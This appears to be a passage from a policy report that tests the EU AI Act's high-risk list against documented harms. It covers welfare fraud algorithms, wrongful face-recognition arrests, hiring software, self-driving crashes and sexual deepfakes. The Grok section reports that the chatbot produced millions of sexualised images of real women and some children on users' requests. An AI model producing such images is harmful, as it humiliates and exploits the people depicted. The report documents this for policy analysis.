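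The share of incidents classed as high-risk fell from 35% to 26%, but the number of them stayed at about 420. The earlier version attributed 426 incidents, 35% of its total, to malicious actors, so it must have contained roughly 1,200 incidents. The tracker now covers 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Either almost none of the 400 or so new incidents were high-risk, or the tool moved some of the older ones to a lower class.

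Both probably happened. The mix of incidents has certainly changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents, and that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Annex III names few such uses, so its share of the total would fall even if harm from the listed uses stayed the same. But schools, employers and police forces still use AI, and it would be odd if their use of it had added almost nothing to the high-risk total. The researchers also revised the tool between versions.

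The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small reliability test in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two experts scored only 0.56 against each other on the AI Act's risk levels. Four of the eight models scored below zero against the verdict the experts reached after discussion, though the model the tracker was using was not one of them. The models did worse on the risk levels than on any other label, including the severity of the harm and its cause.

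The researchers then added five clarifications to the instructions, after which the best model agreed with the experts' verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. One of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, had proposed the clarifications after reading the models' reasoning on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. The researchers plan to hold back some incidents for a fair test and to reclassify the whole database, so the 26% figure will probably change again.

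The two exercises differ in more ways than the accuracy of the sorting:

| | European Commission | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Database | AIM, collected automatically from the news | AI Incident Database, submitted by the public and checked by editors |
| Period | January 2024 to May 2025 | All years |
| Incidents | 3,791 | About 1,600 |
| Sorted by | The Commission, in what it calls desk research | A language model |
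| Categories | Parts of the Act, with separate groups for incidents outside it and for hypothetical risks | Four levels of risk |
| High-risk | About 10% in Annex III areas, about 10% in Annex I | 26% |
| Prohibited | An unknown part of about 20% | 5% |

The biggest difference is in the categories. The Commission matched each incident to a part of the law and could record that it belonged to none. The tracker has to give every incident one of the Act's four risk levels. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, uses the same four levels and has the same limitation. A drone strike is outside the Act, but a model that has to choose a level could reasonably label it high-risk or even unacceptable.

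The tracker's levels also combine categories that the Commission kept apart. A crash caused by a self-driving car and a wrongful rejection by a recruitment program can both count as high-risk, though the first concerns Annex I and the second Annex III. The tracker's 26% should therefore be compared with the sum of the Commission's two shares, about 20%. The remaining gap is small given how differently the two groups worked, but the agreement may be partly luck. The tracker covers older incidents, which should raise its high-risk share, and has no category for cases outside the Act, which could raise or lower it.

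### What a share of incidents can show

Even if the Commission's figures were exact, the share of harm covered by the high-risk list would depend on which incidents are counted. The areas of Annex III account for about 10% of all 3,791 incidents, or 20% with Annex I. Excluding incidents that fall outside the Act or under other EU law raises these shares to just under 20% and just under 40%. The higher shares make the list look better, and I think it is fairer to leave out copyright incidents, since nobody expected a law on safety and fundamental rights to settle disputes over training data.

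That half depends largely on how the OECD defines an incident. Its definition includes breaches of intellectual property and labour rights and harm to property or the environment. Under a narrower definition, the database would have left out many of the copyright cases, and Annex III would have covered a larger share of the incidents. Military uses also count as outside the Act, and their exclusion is a more serious problem. Respondents had named them as the greatest danger in 2020, but a reader who relied on the list would have had no warning of them.

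A high share would not prove much either, since vaguer list entries would have raised it. Shares are more useful for following one database over time if the sorting method stays the same, but the tracker's method has changed.

The evidence for individual gaps is more reliable than any of the percentages. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that the bans did not cover software for making sexual deepfakes, whatever share of the 3,791 incidents those cases made up.

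Neither exercise tested the list for false alarms, which would have meant checking each entry in Annex III for uses that had caused no harm. The Commission published no such count. Its examples touch on seven of the eight areas, all but critical infrastructure, and include no failure in dispatching the emergency services. These are the two entries for which the Commission had found no indication of harm in 2021. But the examples are only a selection, and 17 months is a short time for a rare disaster to occur, so this is not yet evidence that the drafters were wrong to list them.

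## Welfare checks, face recognition, hiring and self-driving cars: listed uses that caused harm

In its 2026 check, the Commission found harm from several uses listed in Annex III, but it looked only at incidents from 2024 and 2025. The check therefore could not show whether the Commission had foreseen this harm in its April 2021 proposal or had listed uses already known to cause harm. Four uses have a public record long enough to test this: scoring benefit claimants for fraud, police face recognition, hiring software and automated driving.

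### Welfare fraud scoring

The 2021 proposal classed software as high-risk if public authorities used it to judge who was eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The entry did not mention fraud detection, but in 2026 the European Commission treated the list as probably covering an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefit as possible fraudsters.

The best-documented case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for families on high incomes to 96% for some of the poorest. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so parents may have to return some of the money. In 2013 the tax office, which runs the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to find suspicious claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked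 together with the rules around it:

1. The model scored each application or renewal for the risk that it was inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores. The model also adjusted itself over time without any programmer changing it.
2. After a high score, the tax office suspended payments and an official reviewed the case. The official could not see what had produced the score.
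3. The official could label the parent a fraudster however small the mistake. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid.
4. If a parent with this label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments.

Poor families often owed the most because they had received the most. The tax office also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue claims whether or not the accusations were right. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

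The Dutch child benefit scandal led to debt, evictions and divorces. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more. Social workers removed over 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and the tax office admitted to giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. By February 2024 the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts, most of it connected to the scandal (NL Times, *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit*, 2024).

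None of these figures measures the damage done by the algorithm alone. Amnesty International describes the model as a small part of the scandal. Parents had been losing their benefits since 2004, nine years before the tax office introduced the model, and the harsh repayment rules would have ruined some families even without it. Social workers may also have had other reasons for removing some of the children.

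The number of victims is in dispute. At least 20,000 parents who were not really victims received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), citing an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary accepted that members of parliament had good reason to ask questions about this. The number of people compensated is therefore a poor measure of the number harmed, though there is no doubt that serious harm occurred.

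That harm was public well before the Commission's proposal in April 2021. The scandal came to light in 2018. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority published its findings on how the tax office had used applicants' nationality. In December a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government fell in January 2021. Amnesty published its account of the model in October 2021, but it drew heavily on these earlier investigations.

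The Dutch government used another well-known system, SyRI, to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system's use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court did not find that SyRI had falsely accused anybody, so the ruling is evidence of a breach of rights rather than of harm like that in the benefits scandal, in which people lost their money and homes. Besides SyRI, the European Commission had cited suspected discrimination in the profiling of unemployed people in Denmark, Poland and Austria.

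Journalists and campaigners have since examined similar systems elsewhere in Europe:

- **France.** In November 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions of a model that the national family benefits agency uses to choose whom to check. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor district all raised a household's score. Fifteen organisations challenged the system before France's highest administrative court in October 2024.
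- **Sweden.** In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed data on more than 6,000 people whom the social insurance agency had investigated in 2017 over payments for looking after sick children. The agency's model had wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes more often than others.
- **Denmark.** Amnesty studied the fraud detection tools of the Danish welfare authority and warned that they could discriminate against disabled people, migrants, refugees and people on low incomes, according to Digital Watch's *Amnesty International raises alarm over AI-driven discrimination in Danish welfare system*.
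- **Britain.** In June 2024 *The Guardian* reported that about two thirds of the housing benefit claims that a government algorithm had marked as high-risk over three years were legitimate. Officials had needlessly investigated more than 200,000 people.

These findings vary in strength. The Swedish journalists could compare the model's flags with the outcome of each investigation. The French group could show what raised a score, but not how often innocent people lost money because of it. Amnesty warned only of a risk in Denmark. The British figure counts unnecessary checks, most of which were presumably far less damaging than what happened to the Dutch families.

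Several of the systems were also old. The French agency had been scoring households since 2010, and the Swedish data came from 2017. Much of the harm reported after 2021 had therefore already happened when the Commission wrote its list. The Commission can claim some credit for expecting problems in countries where nobody had yet found them, but it had good reason to expect them. It had noted in its impact assessment that Finland, Germany, Estonia and other countries also used AI in welfare.

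### Face recognition by police

The proposal mostly banned live identification, but the best-known wrongful arrests came from searches of recorded images, which it classed as high-risk.

In such a search, software converts the face in a picture, often a frame from a security camera, into a set of numbers. It compares these with the numbers for faces in a database, such as police photographs or driving licences, and returns the closest matches. It can return candidates even if the culprit is not in the database, so the top candidate may just be someone who looks similar. Detectives may then show that person's photograph to a witness in a line-up. The witness may well choose it, because the software selected the person for looking like the culprit. The witness's choice therefore adds little independent evidence.

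The software also makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on the simpler task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

The first widely known wrongful arrest involving face recognition was that of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred security image, and a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him from a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours. *The New York Times* reported the case in June 2020. Two earlier arrests became public in the following months. Detroit police had arrested Michael Oliver in 2019,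 and New Jersey police had arrested Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in jail for a crime committed about 30 miles from where he was at the time.

All three cases were in the press before April 2021. The European Commission's evidence on face recognition was mostly European and mostly about privacy. It cited a fine for a Swedish school, a French regulator's objection to trials in high schools, and a British appeal ruling of August 2020 against the police in South Wales. The judges in that case criticised the lack of clear rules on whom the police could put on a watchlist and where they could use the cameras. The Commission also noted that some systems classify white men's faces well and Black women's badly. The risk of misidentification was therefore already known in both Europe and the United States, and its consequences were also known in the United States.

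In January 2025 *The Washington Post* counted at least eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. They included three arrests from after the Commission's proposal:

| Person | Arrested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alonzo Sawyer | 2022, Maryland | Spent nine days in jail over an assault on a bus driver |
| Randal Reid | 2022, Georgia | Spent about six days in jail over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited |
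| Porcha Woodruff | 2023, Detroit | Police held her for about 11 hours over a carjacking while she was eight months pregnant |

The number of known wrongful arrests has grown since. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Another arrest, made in Maryland in June 2021, came to light late, and the AI Incident Database added it in 2026.

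The known wrongful arrests, around ten in total, show that harm from police face recognition exists and has continued, but not how common it is. The total is small beside the number of searches. The head of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used its software nearly a million times. But nobody knows how many wrongful arrests go unnoticed. *The Washington Post* found in October 2024 that police often did not tell suspects that software had identified them, and people who do not know about the search cannot blame it for their arrest. People who plead guilty to avoid a trial will also rarely appear in the count.

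The arrests also depended on poor police work. Detectives could have checked Williams's alibi or noticed that the carjacker on the video was not visibly pregnant. Detroit acknowledged this in a settlement with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up held directly after one.

The documented harms of live face recognition have been milder so far. In London in February 2024, police cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, and officers stopped and questioned him before letting him go. This is weak evidence that the Commission banned the wrong use, because it objected to the surveillance of everyone who walks past, which happens even when the system makes no mistakes. But the proposal's ranking of uses by severity was a poor guide to where wrongful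 arrests would occur.

### Hiring software

*Employment*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help desk, now gives automated job matching and ranking as an example of what the recruitment entry in Annex III covers.

Hiring programs can repeat past bias because developers train them on past decisions. If an employer has mostly hired men, features that are common in men's CVs will correlate with success, and the program will favour them even if the data leave out applicants' sex. Removing names from the CVs isn't enough, because schools, hobbies, gaps in employment and choice of words can still reveal an applicant's sex.

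The standard example in hiring is a program that Amazon engineers began building in 2014. It rated applicants from one to five stars and was trained on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. According to a Reuters report of October 2018, the program marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon edited the program to treat these terms neutrally but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017 and said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

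By that account, Amazon's tool was a near miss, since the company caught the fault before relying on the results. Other evidence from before 2021 was closer to actual harm. The European Commission cited research in which software showed advertisements for well-paid jobs to men more often than to women. But the Commission had few documented victims of discrimination in the screening of applications, though it had good reasons to expect it.

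The most important later case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that thousands of employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and was rejected for all of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in California in February 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

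Workday argued that it was not responsible because the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because it allegedly carried out part of their hiring. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide who had applied through Workday since September 2020. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she extended the case to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought.

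These rulings decided whom Mobley could sue and who could join him, but not whether Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone. A very fast rejection could come from a biased program or from a simple filter for a required qualification. The lawsuit therefore supports the Commission's decision to list hiring, but doesn't confirm that the harm occurred.

In a cruder case, iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors, agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a discrimination lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agency said that in 2020 the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. The list only partly anticipated this harm. Hiring was a listed use, but experts had feared that discrimination would come about in a different way. Here someone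 had set an age limit, and a program that only applies such a limit may not count as AI under the Act.

Annex III also listed software used to dismiss workers, and the evidence for this use is better. In 2020, drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands over "robo-firing", their term for having their accounts cancelled after software flagged them for fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal agreed with several of them and found that Uber's human reviewers had little more than a symbolic role. The drivers sued before the Commission published its list, but the court made this finding afterward.

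Of the four uses, recruitment and dismissal come closest to a real forecast. The Commission listed them when the public record consisted largely of near misses, disputed complaints and research on advertising. The evidence has grown only modestly since then, although the software has handled over a billion rejections. The danger may have been smaller than people feared, or rejected applicants may be unable to see why they failed. Employers and software companies hold the records that could settle the question, so the Workday lawsuit matters even before a verdict.

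### Automated driving

The Parliament had named automated driving explicitly in 2020, while the Commission's proposal covered it only indirectly, through future rules for vehicles. The Commission still described the danger clearly in its impact assessment, with the example of an image recognition system that fails in an unexpected road situation and endangers passengers and pedestrians. It also noted that separate rules on automated vehicles would apply from July 2022 and require manufacturers to assess risks, including those from AI.

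On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing.

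Two further decisions by Uber made the crash more likely. Its engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid needless emergency stops. They had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while the automated system was in control. The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor.

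Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with an automated test car, but drivers had died earlier while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. This is hard because people pay less attention to a task when a machine performs it well most of the time. Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when neither he nor the system braked for a lorry crossing the road.

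Since June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems. The first figures, for July 2021 to mid-May 2022, showed 392 crashes with driver assistance, six of them fatal, and 130 with automated systems that do not depend on a human driver. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in which it had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones where foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part.

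The raw counts can't be compared fairly between manufacturers. Tesla's cars send it data automatically, so it learns of crashes of a kind that other companies may never hear about, and the reports do not include the distance driven. NHTSA also relaxed some of the reporting requirements in June 2025, so a fall in the totals after that date would not necessarily mean safer roads.

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, have caused far fewer documented injuries. In the most notorious crash, in San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as its software was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver, and General Motors stopped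 funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo, the largest American operator, has a much better record. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless trips up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities and reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company made this comparison itself, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because drivers do not report every accident, but a difference this large would be difficult to explain by reporting errors alone. Automated driving has therefore harmed people in the way that the Parliament feared, but it may also be preventing more injuries than it causes, which a list of dangerous uses cannot show.

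The European Commission's check also has a weakness on road vehicles. The Commission expected the rules on Annex I products to reduce the harm from self-driving vehicles once they applied. But the Act reaches cars only through future vehicle legislation, so the reduction depends on rules that lawmakers still have to write.

### How much of this was foresight

These hits were largely records of past harm. Newspapers had already reported that three of the four uses had hurt identifiable people before the Commission published its list.

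| Use | On record before 21 April 2021 | Evidence since then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare fraud scoring | Dutch benefits scandal, SyRI ruling | Findings in France, Sweden, Denmark and Britain | Known harm |
| Police face recognition | Three wrongful arrests in the United States | Several more arrests | Known harm |
| Hiring software | Amazon's abandoned tool, biased job advertising | iTutorGroup settlement, Workday lawsuit undecided | Partial hit |
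| Dismissal by software | Complaints by Uber drivers | Dutch appeal ruling against Uber | Hit |
| Automated driving | Deaths in 2016 and 2018 | Fatal Autopilot crashes, Cruise accident | Known harm |

Someone who followed the news in early 2021 could have listed welfare checks, face recognition and self-driving cars without any method for assessing risk. The Commission's ten criteria and its catalogue of 132 uses added nothing for these three. They may have helped identify employment as high-risk, since the evidence there was thinner, although worries about biased hiring software were common by then.

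A broad entry arguably still contains a prediction. Evidence that one Dutch system violated privacy does not imply that a Swedish one wrongly suspects women. By listing all such systems, the Commission predicted that the problem was general, and later investigations mostly supported this. It was a safe prediction, though, because welfare offices in different countries had similar aims and trained their models on similar kinds of data, so it deserves less credit than naming a type of harm that nobody had yet seen.

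A defender of the list would answer that prediction was never its main purpose, because a law should protect people from known dangers. The European Commission openly made past harm one of its criteria. Leaving out welfare scoring three months after it had helped to bring down a government would have been negligent, even if including it is little evidence that the drafters could predict harm. On this view, the cases after 2021 also count in the list's favour, because the harm continued despite publicity and embarrassment.

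This reply is convincing as a defence of the law, but the later cases are of two kinds. Some are old harms that came to light late, such as the errors in the Swedish data from 2017 and the iTutorGroup rejections of 2020. They show that harm was more widespread than people knew, but are little evidence of whether it continued. Others happened after the proposal, including the arrests of Sawyer, Reid and Woodruff, the Cruise accident and many of the British benefit checks. These involved systems whose dangers were already known, and some involved the same police force that had arrested Robert Williams.

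The continuing harm also does not show that the AI Act has failed, because most of the cases happened outside the EU and the duties for Annex III uses will not apply until December 2027. National authorities in the Netherlands, the country with the most reason to solve the problem, had not solved it on their own either. In May 2026, more than five years after the Dutch government fell, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

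## Sexual and political deepfakes: harms the EU first met with a label

By April 2021 researchers had documented the harm deepfakes do to women at least as well as they had documented wrongful arrests from face recognition. The Commission put police face recognition on its high-risk list but proposed requiring only a disclosure notice for deepfakes. Five years later the EU banned software that makes sexual deepfakes.

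### What was known by 2021

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed detection software, reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice the 7,964 it had found in December 2018. Pornography made up 96% of the 2019 total, and everyone shown on the specialised pornographic sites was a woman. The four largest of those sites had drawn more than 134 million views.

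Deeptrace sold protection against deepfakes, so it stood to gain from a high count. But it counted only videos, and still pictures were easier to make. In June 2019 a programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude for $50. He withdrew it within days, after press reports, but copies kept circulating. In October 2020 Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, found that a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made fake nudes from pictures of more than 100,000 women. Most were private individuals, and some appeared to be minors.

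In *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security*, circulated in 2018 and published in 2019, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron expected deepfakes to be used to exploit people sexually, blackmail them and sabotage their careers. They also expected harm to society, for example from a convincing fake of a candidate released on the eve of an election, too late to be corrected. They described a "liar's dividend" as well, meaning that a politician caught on a real recording can call it a fake once people know that recordings can be faked. Sexual deepfakes were already harming people when they wrote, but the political harms were still almost entirely predictions.

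### The laws of 2019

Lawmakers in three American states and China acted on one or both of these fears before the Commission had published even its White Paper.

| Law | In force from | What it did | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sexual images | July 2019 | Made it a crime to share or sell a faked nude image of a recognisable person | Applied only if the sender meant to coerce, harass or intimidate |
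| Texas, elections | September 2019 | Made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to injure a candidate or sway the result | Video only |
| California, sexual images | January 2020 | Let victims sue people who made and disclosed faked sexual material, or knowingly passed it on | Victims had to find the culprit and pay for a lawsuit |
| California, elections | January 2020 | Let candidates sue over deceptive audio or images spread within 60 days of an election | Allowed fakes that carried a label |
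| China, online audio and video | January 2020 | Required a prominent label on audio and video faked with deep learning, and forbade its use for false news | Relied on platforms to find unlabelled material |

The two laws on sexual images responded to a known harm, so they were not forecasts. They still correctly identified the nature of the harm and therefore who needed a remedy. The election laws were predictions, because even the most notorious doctored political video of 2019, which made the American politician Nancy Pelosi sound drunk, was ordinary footage slowed down.

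All four American laws targeted people who made or spread a fake. None of them reached the company whose software had produced it.

### Why a label did not help

The EU's 2021 draft was closer to the Chinese rule than to the Virginian one, since Article 52 required whoever made a deepfake to disclose that it was artificial. A label can help when the harm comes from deception, as with a forged speech. It does not protect a woman in a faked pornographic video, because sites that specialise in such videos advertise them as fakes, and a viewer who knows that the scene never happened can still use it to humiliate her.

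The duty also did not cover most of the people who make these images. It applied to "users" of AI systems, which the draft defined to exclude anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who faked a nude picture of a classmate would not have had to label it. The makers of the software had no duty about deepfakes until legislators added one during the negotiations, requiring generators to mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

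These rules also came late. The duty to disclose deepfakes began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the European Union gave companies until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks if their generators were already on the market.

In March 2022, less than a year after it proposed the AI Act, the Commission proposed a directive that would make it a crime throughout the EU to spread faked sexual images. Data protection law already restricted what people could do with somebody else's photograph, and many countries punished the spreading of intimate images, but the proposal suggests the Commission did not think these laws were enough. The EU adopted the directive in 2024, and governments have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

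### Nudify apps and Grok

Tools like DeepNude, now usually called "nudify" apps, became cheap and common. In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used one to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into nude pictures, which they shared in messaging groups. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children and AI in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 316 concerned sexualisation, the most common harm to individual children, and another 131 concerned sexual exploitation. The ranking partly reflects which incidents make the news.

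Until the end of 2025, most of this material came from specialised sites and apps that users had to seek out. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, removed that obstacle. xAI also owns the social network X, where users could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph of a real person, and the account posted the result publicly.

Requests for Grok to undress women and children in images multiplied in late December. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's (2026) *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

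The newspaper, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh each estimated how many of the images were sexual. CCDH is a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023. Oh's estimate appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Estimate | Method | Sexualised images | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and reporters checked a selection | At least 1.8 million of women in 9 days | 200,000 |
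| CCDH | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 images | About 3 million of men, women and children in 11 days | 270,000 |
| Oh | Analysis of the images posted in one 24-hour period | About 6,700 an hour | 160,000 |

The daily rates in the last column are calculated from the totals. They differ by less than a factor of two, even though the groups used different samples and definitions, so the order of magnitude is fairly reliable. For comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

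However, none of the three figures is a count of victims. CCDH did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented ones. It also counted a picture as sexual if the person wore only underwear or swimwear.

CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children also needs care, because it is extrapolated from 101 images in a sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all of these images as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's definition was wider than the legal one. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that analysts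 did find illegal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok's image generator, and that users of a dark web forum boasted of making sexual pictures of girls with it.

Governments reacted within days. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 January that Britain's technology minister had demanded urgent action from X and that a Polish lawmaker had cited the episode as a reason to pass digital safety laws. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Some countries, including Malaysia, blocked Grok and lifted the block after xAI added safeguards. On 8 January X restricted image generation on the network to paying customers. About a week later it said that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. When Conger and colleagues published their findings on 22 January, users could still make sexual images in private on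 Grok's separate app and website.

OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an entry in the AIM database, covers the three million images as one incident. A score based on incident counts would weigh it the same as a single faulty parking camera.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new AI rules or should have enforced this law, which already obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Her argument is strong for Grok on X but weaker for nudify apps, because most of them run on small sites outside the law's strictest duties. Enforcement has been slow in Britain too, where the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October.

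### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds child abuse images online and works to remove them, keeps the most useful running count of AI-made examples. In 2025 its analysts, who assess each item against British law, classed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse (IWF, *AI CSAM Report 2026*, 2026). Videos account for much of the increase, with 13 found in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025 (IWF, 2026).

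The foundation identified 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate almost tripled. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex, and most of the children looked between seven and 13 years old, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

These numbers count what analysts found, so they can change when analysts look in different places. But that could hardly explain a rise from 13 videos to more than 3,000. AI-made material is still a small share of the abuse reports the foundation handles.

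Reports from children themselves have also risen. Under-18s in Britain can ask a service called Report Remove to block nude images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of pictures that the children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

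EU criminal law had covered realistic images of child abuse since 2011, whether or not a real child was involved, but it did not mention the tools used to make them. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention these tools either. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026), negotiators agreed in June 2026 on a new directive that will also make it a crime to design, adapt or supply AI systems for making such images.

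### From a notice to a ban

The EU's reversal began in the Council and the Parliament. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed to simplify the AI Act, mainly by postponing duties, and included no new ban. The Council added a ban on nudify apps and child abuse material to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the Parliament adopted an equivalent ban on intimate images made without consent. Both took these positions less than three months after the Grok episode. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final text defines the conditions of the bans more closely than either position had. The bans, part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, have applied since 2 December 2026.

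One of the two new entries in Article 5 covers realistic images, video or audio that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. For the company that puts a system on the market, the test works as follows:

1. If producing such material is the system's intended purpose, the ban applies.
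2. If it is not, the question is whether the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or functions, which users can obtain without significant technical modification. If they cannot, the system is lawful.
3. If they can, the company must have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome, and it must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Without these, the ban applies.

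The recitals, which explain the law's aims, give examples of safeguards, such as removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and watching for abuse. The measures need not be perfect, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An app that makes nude pictures of consenting adults needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

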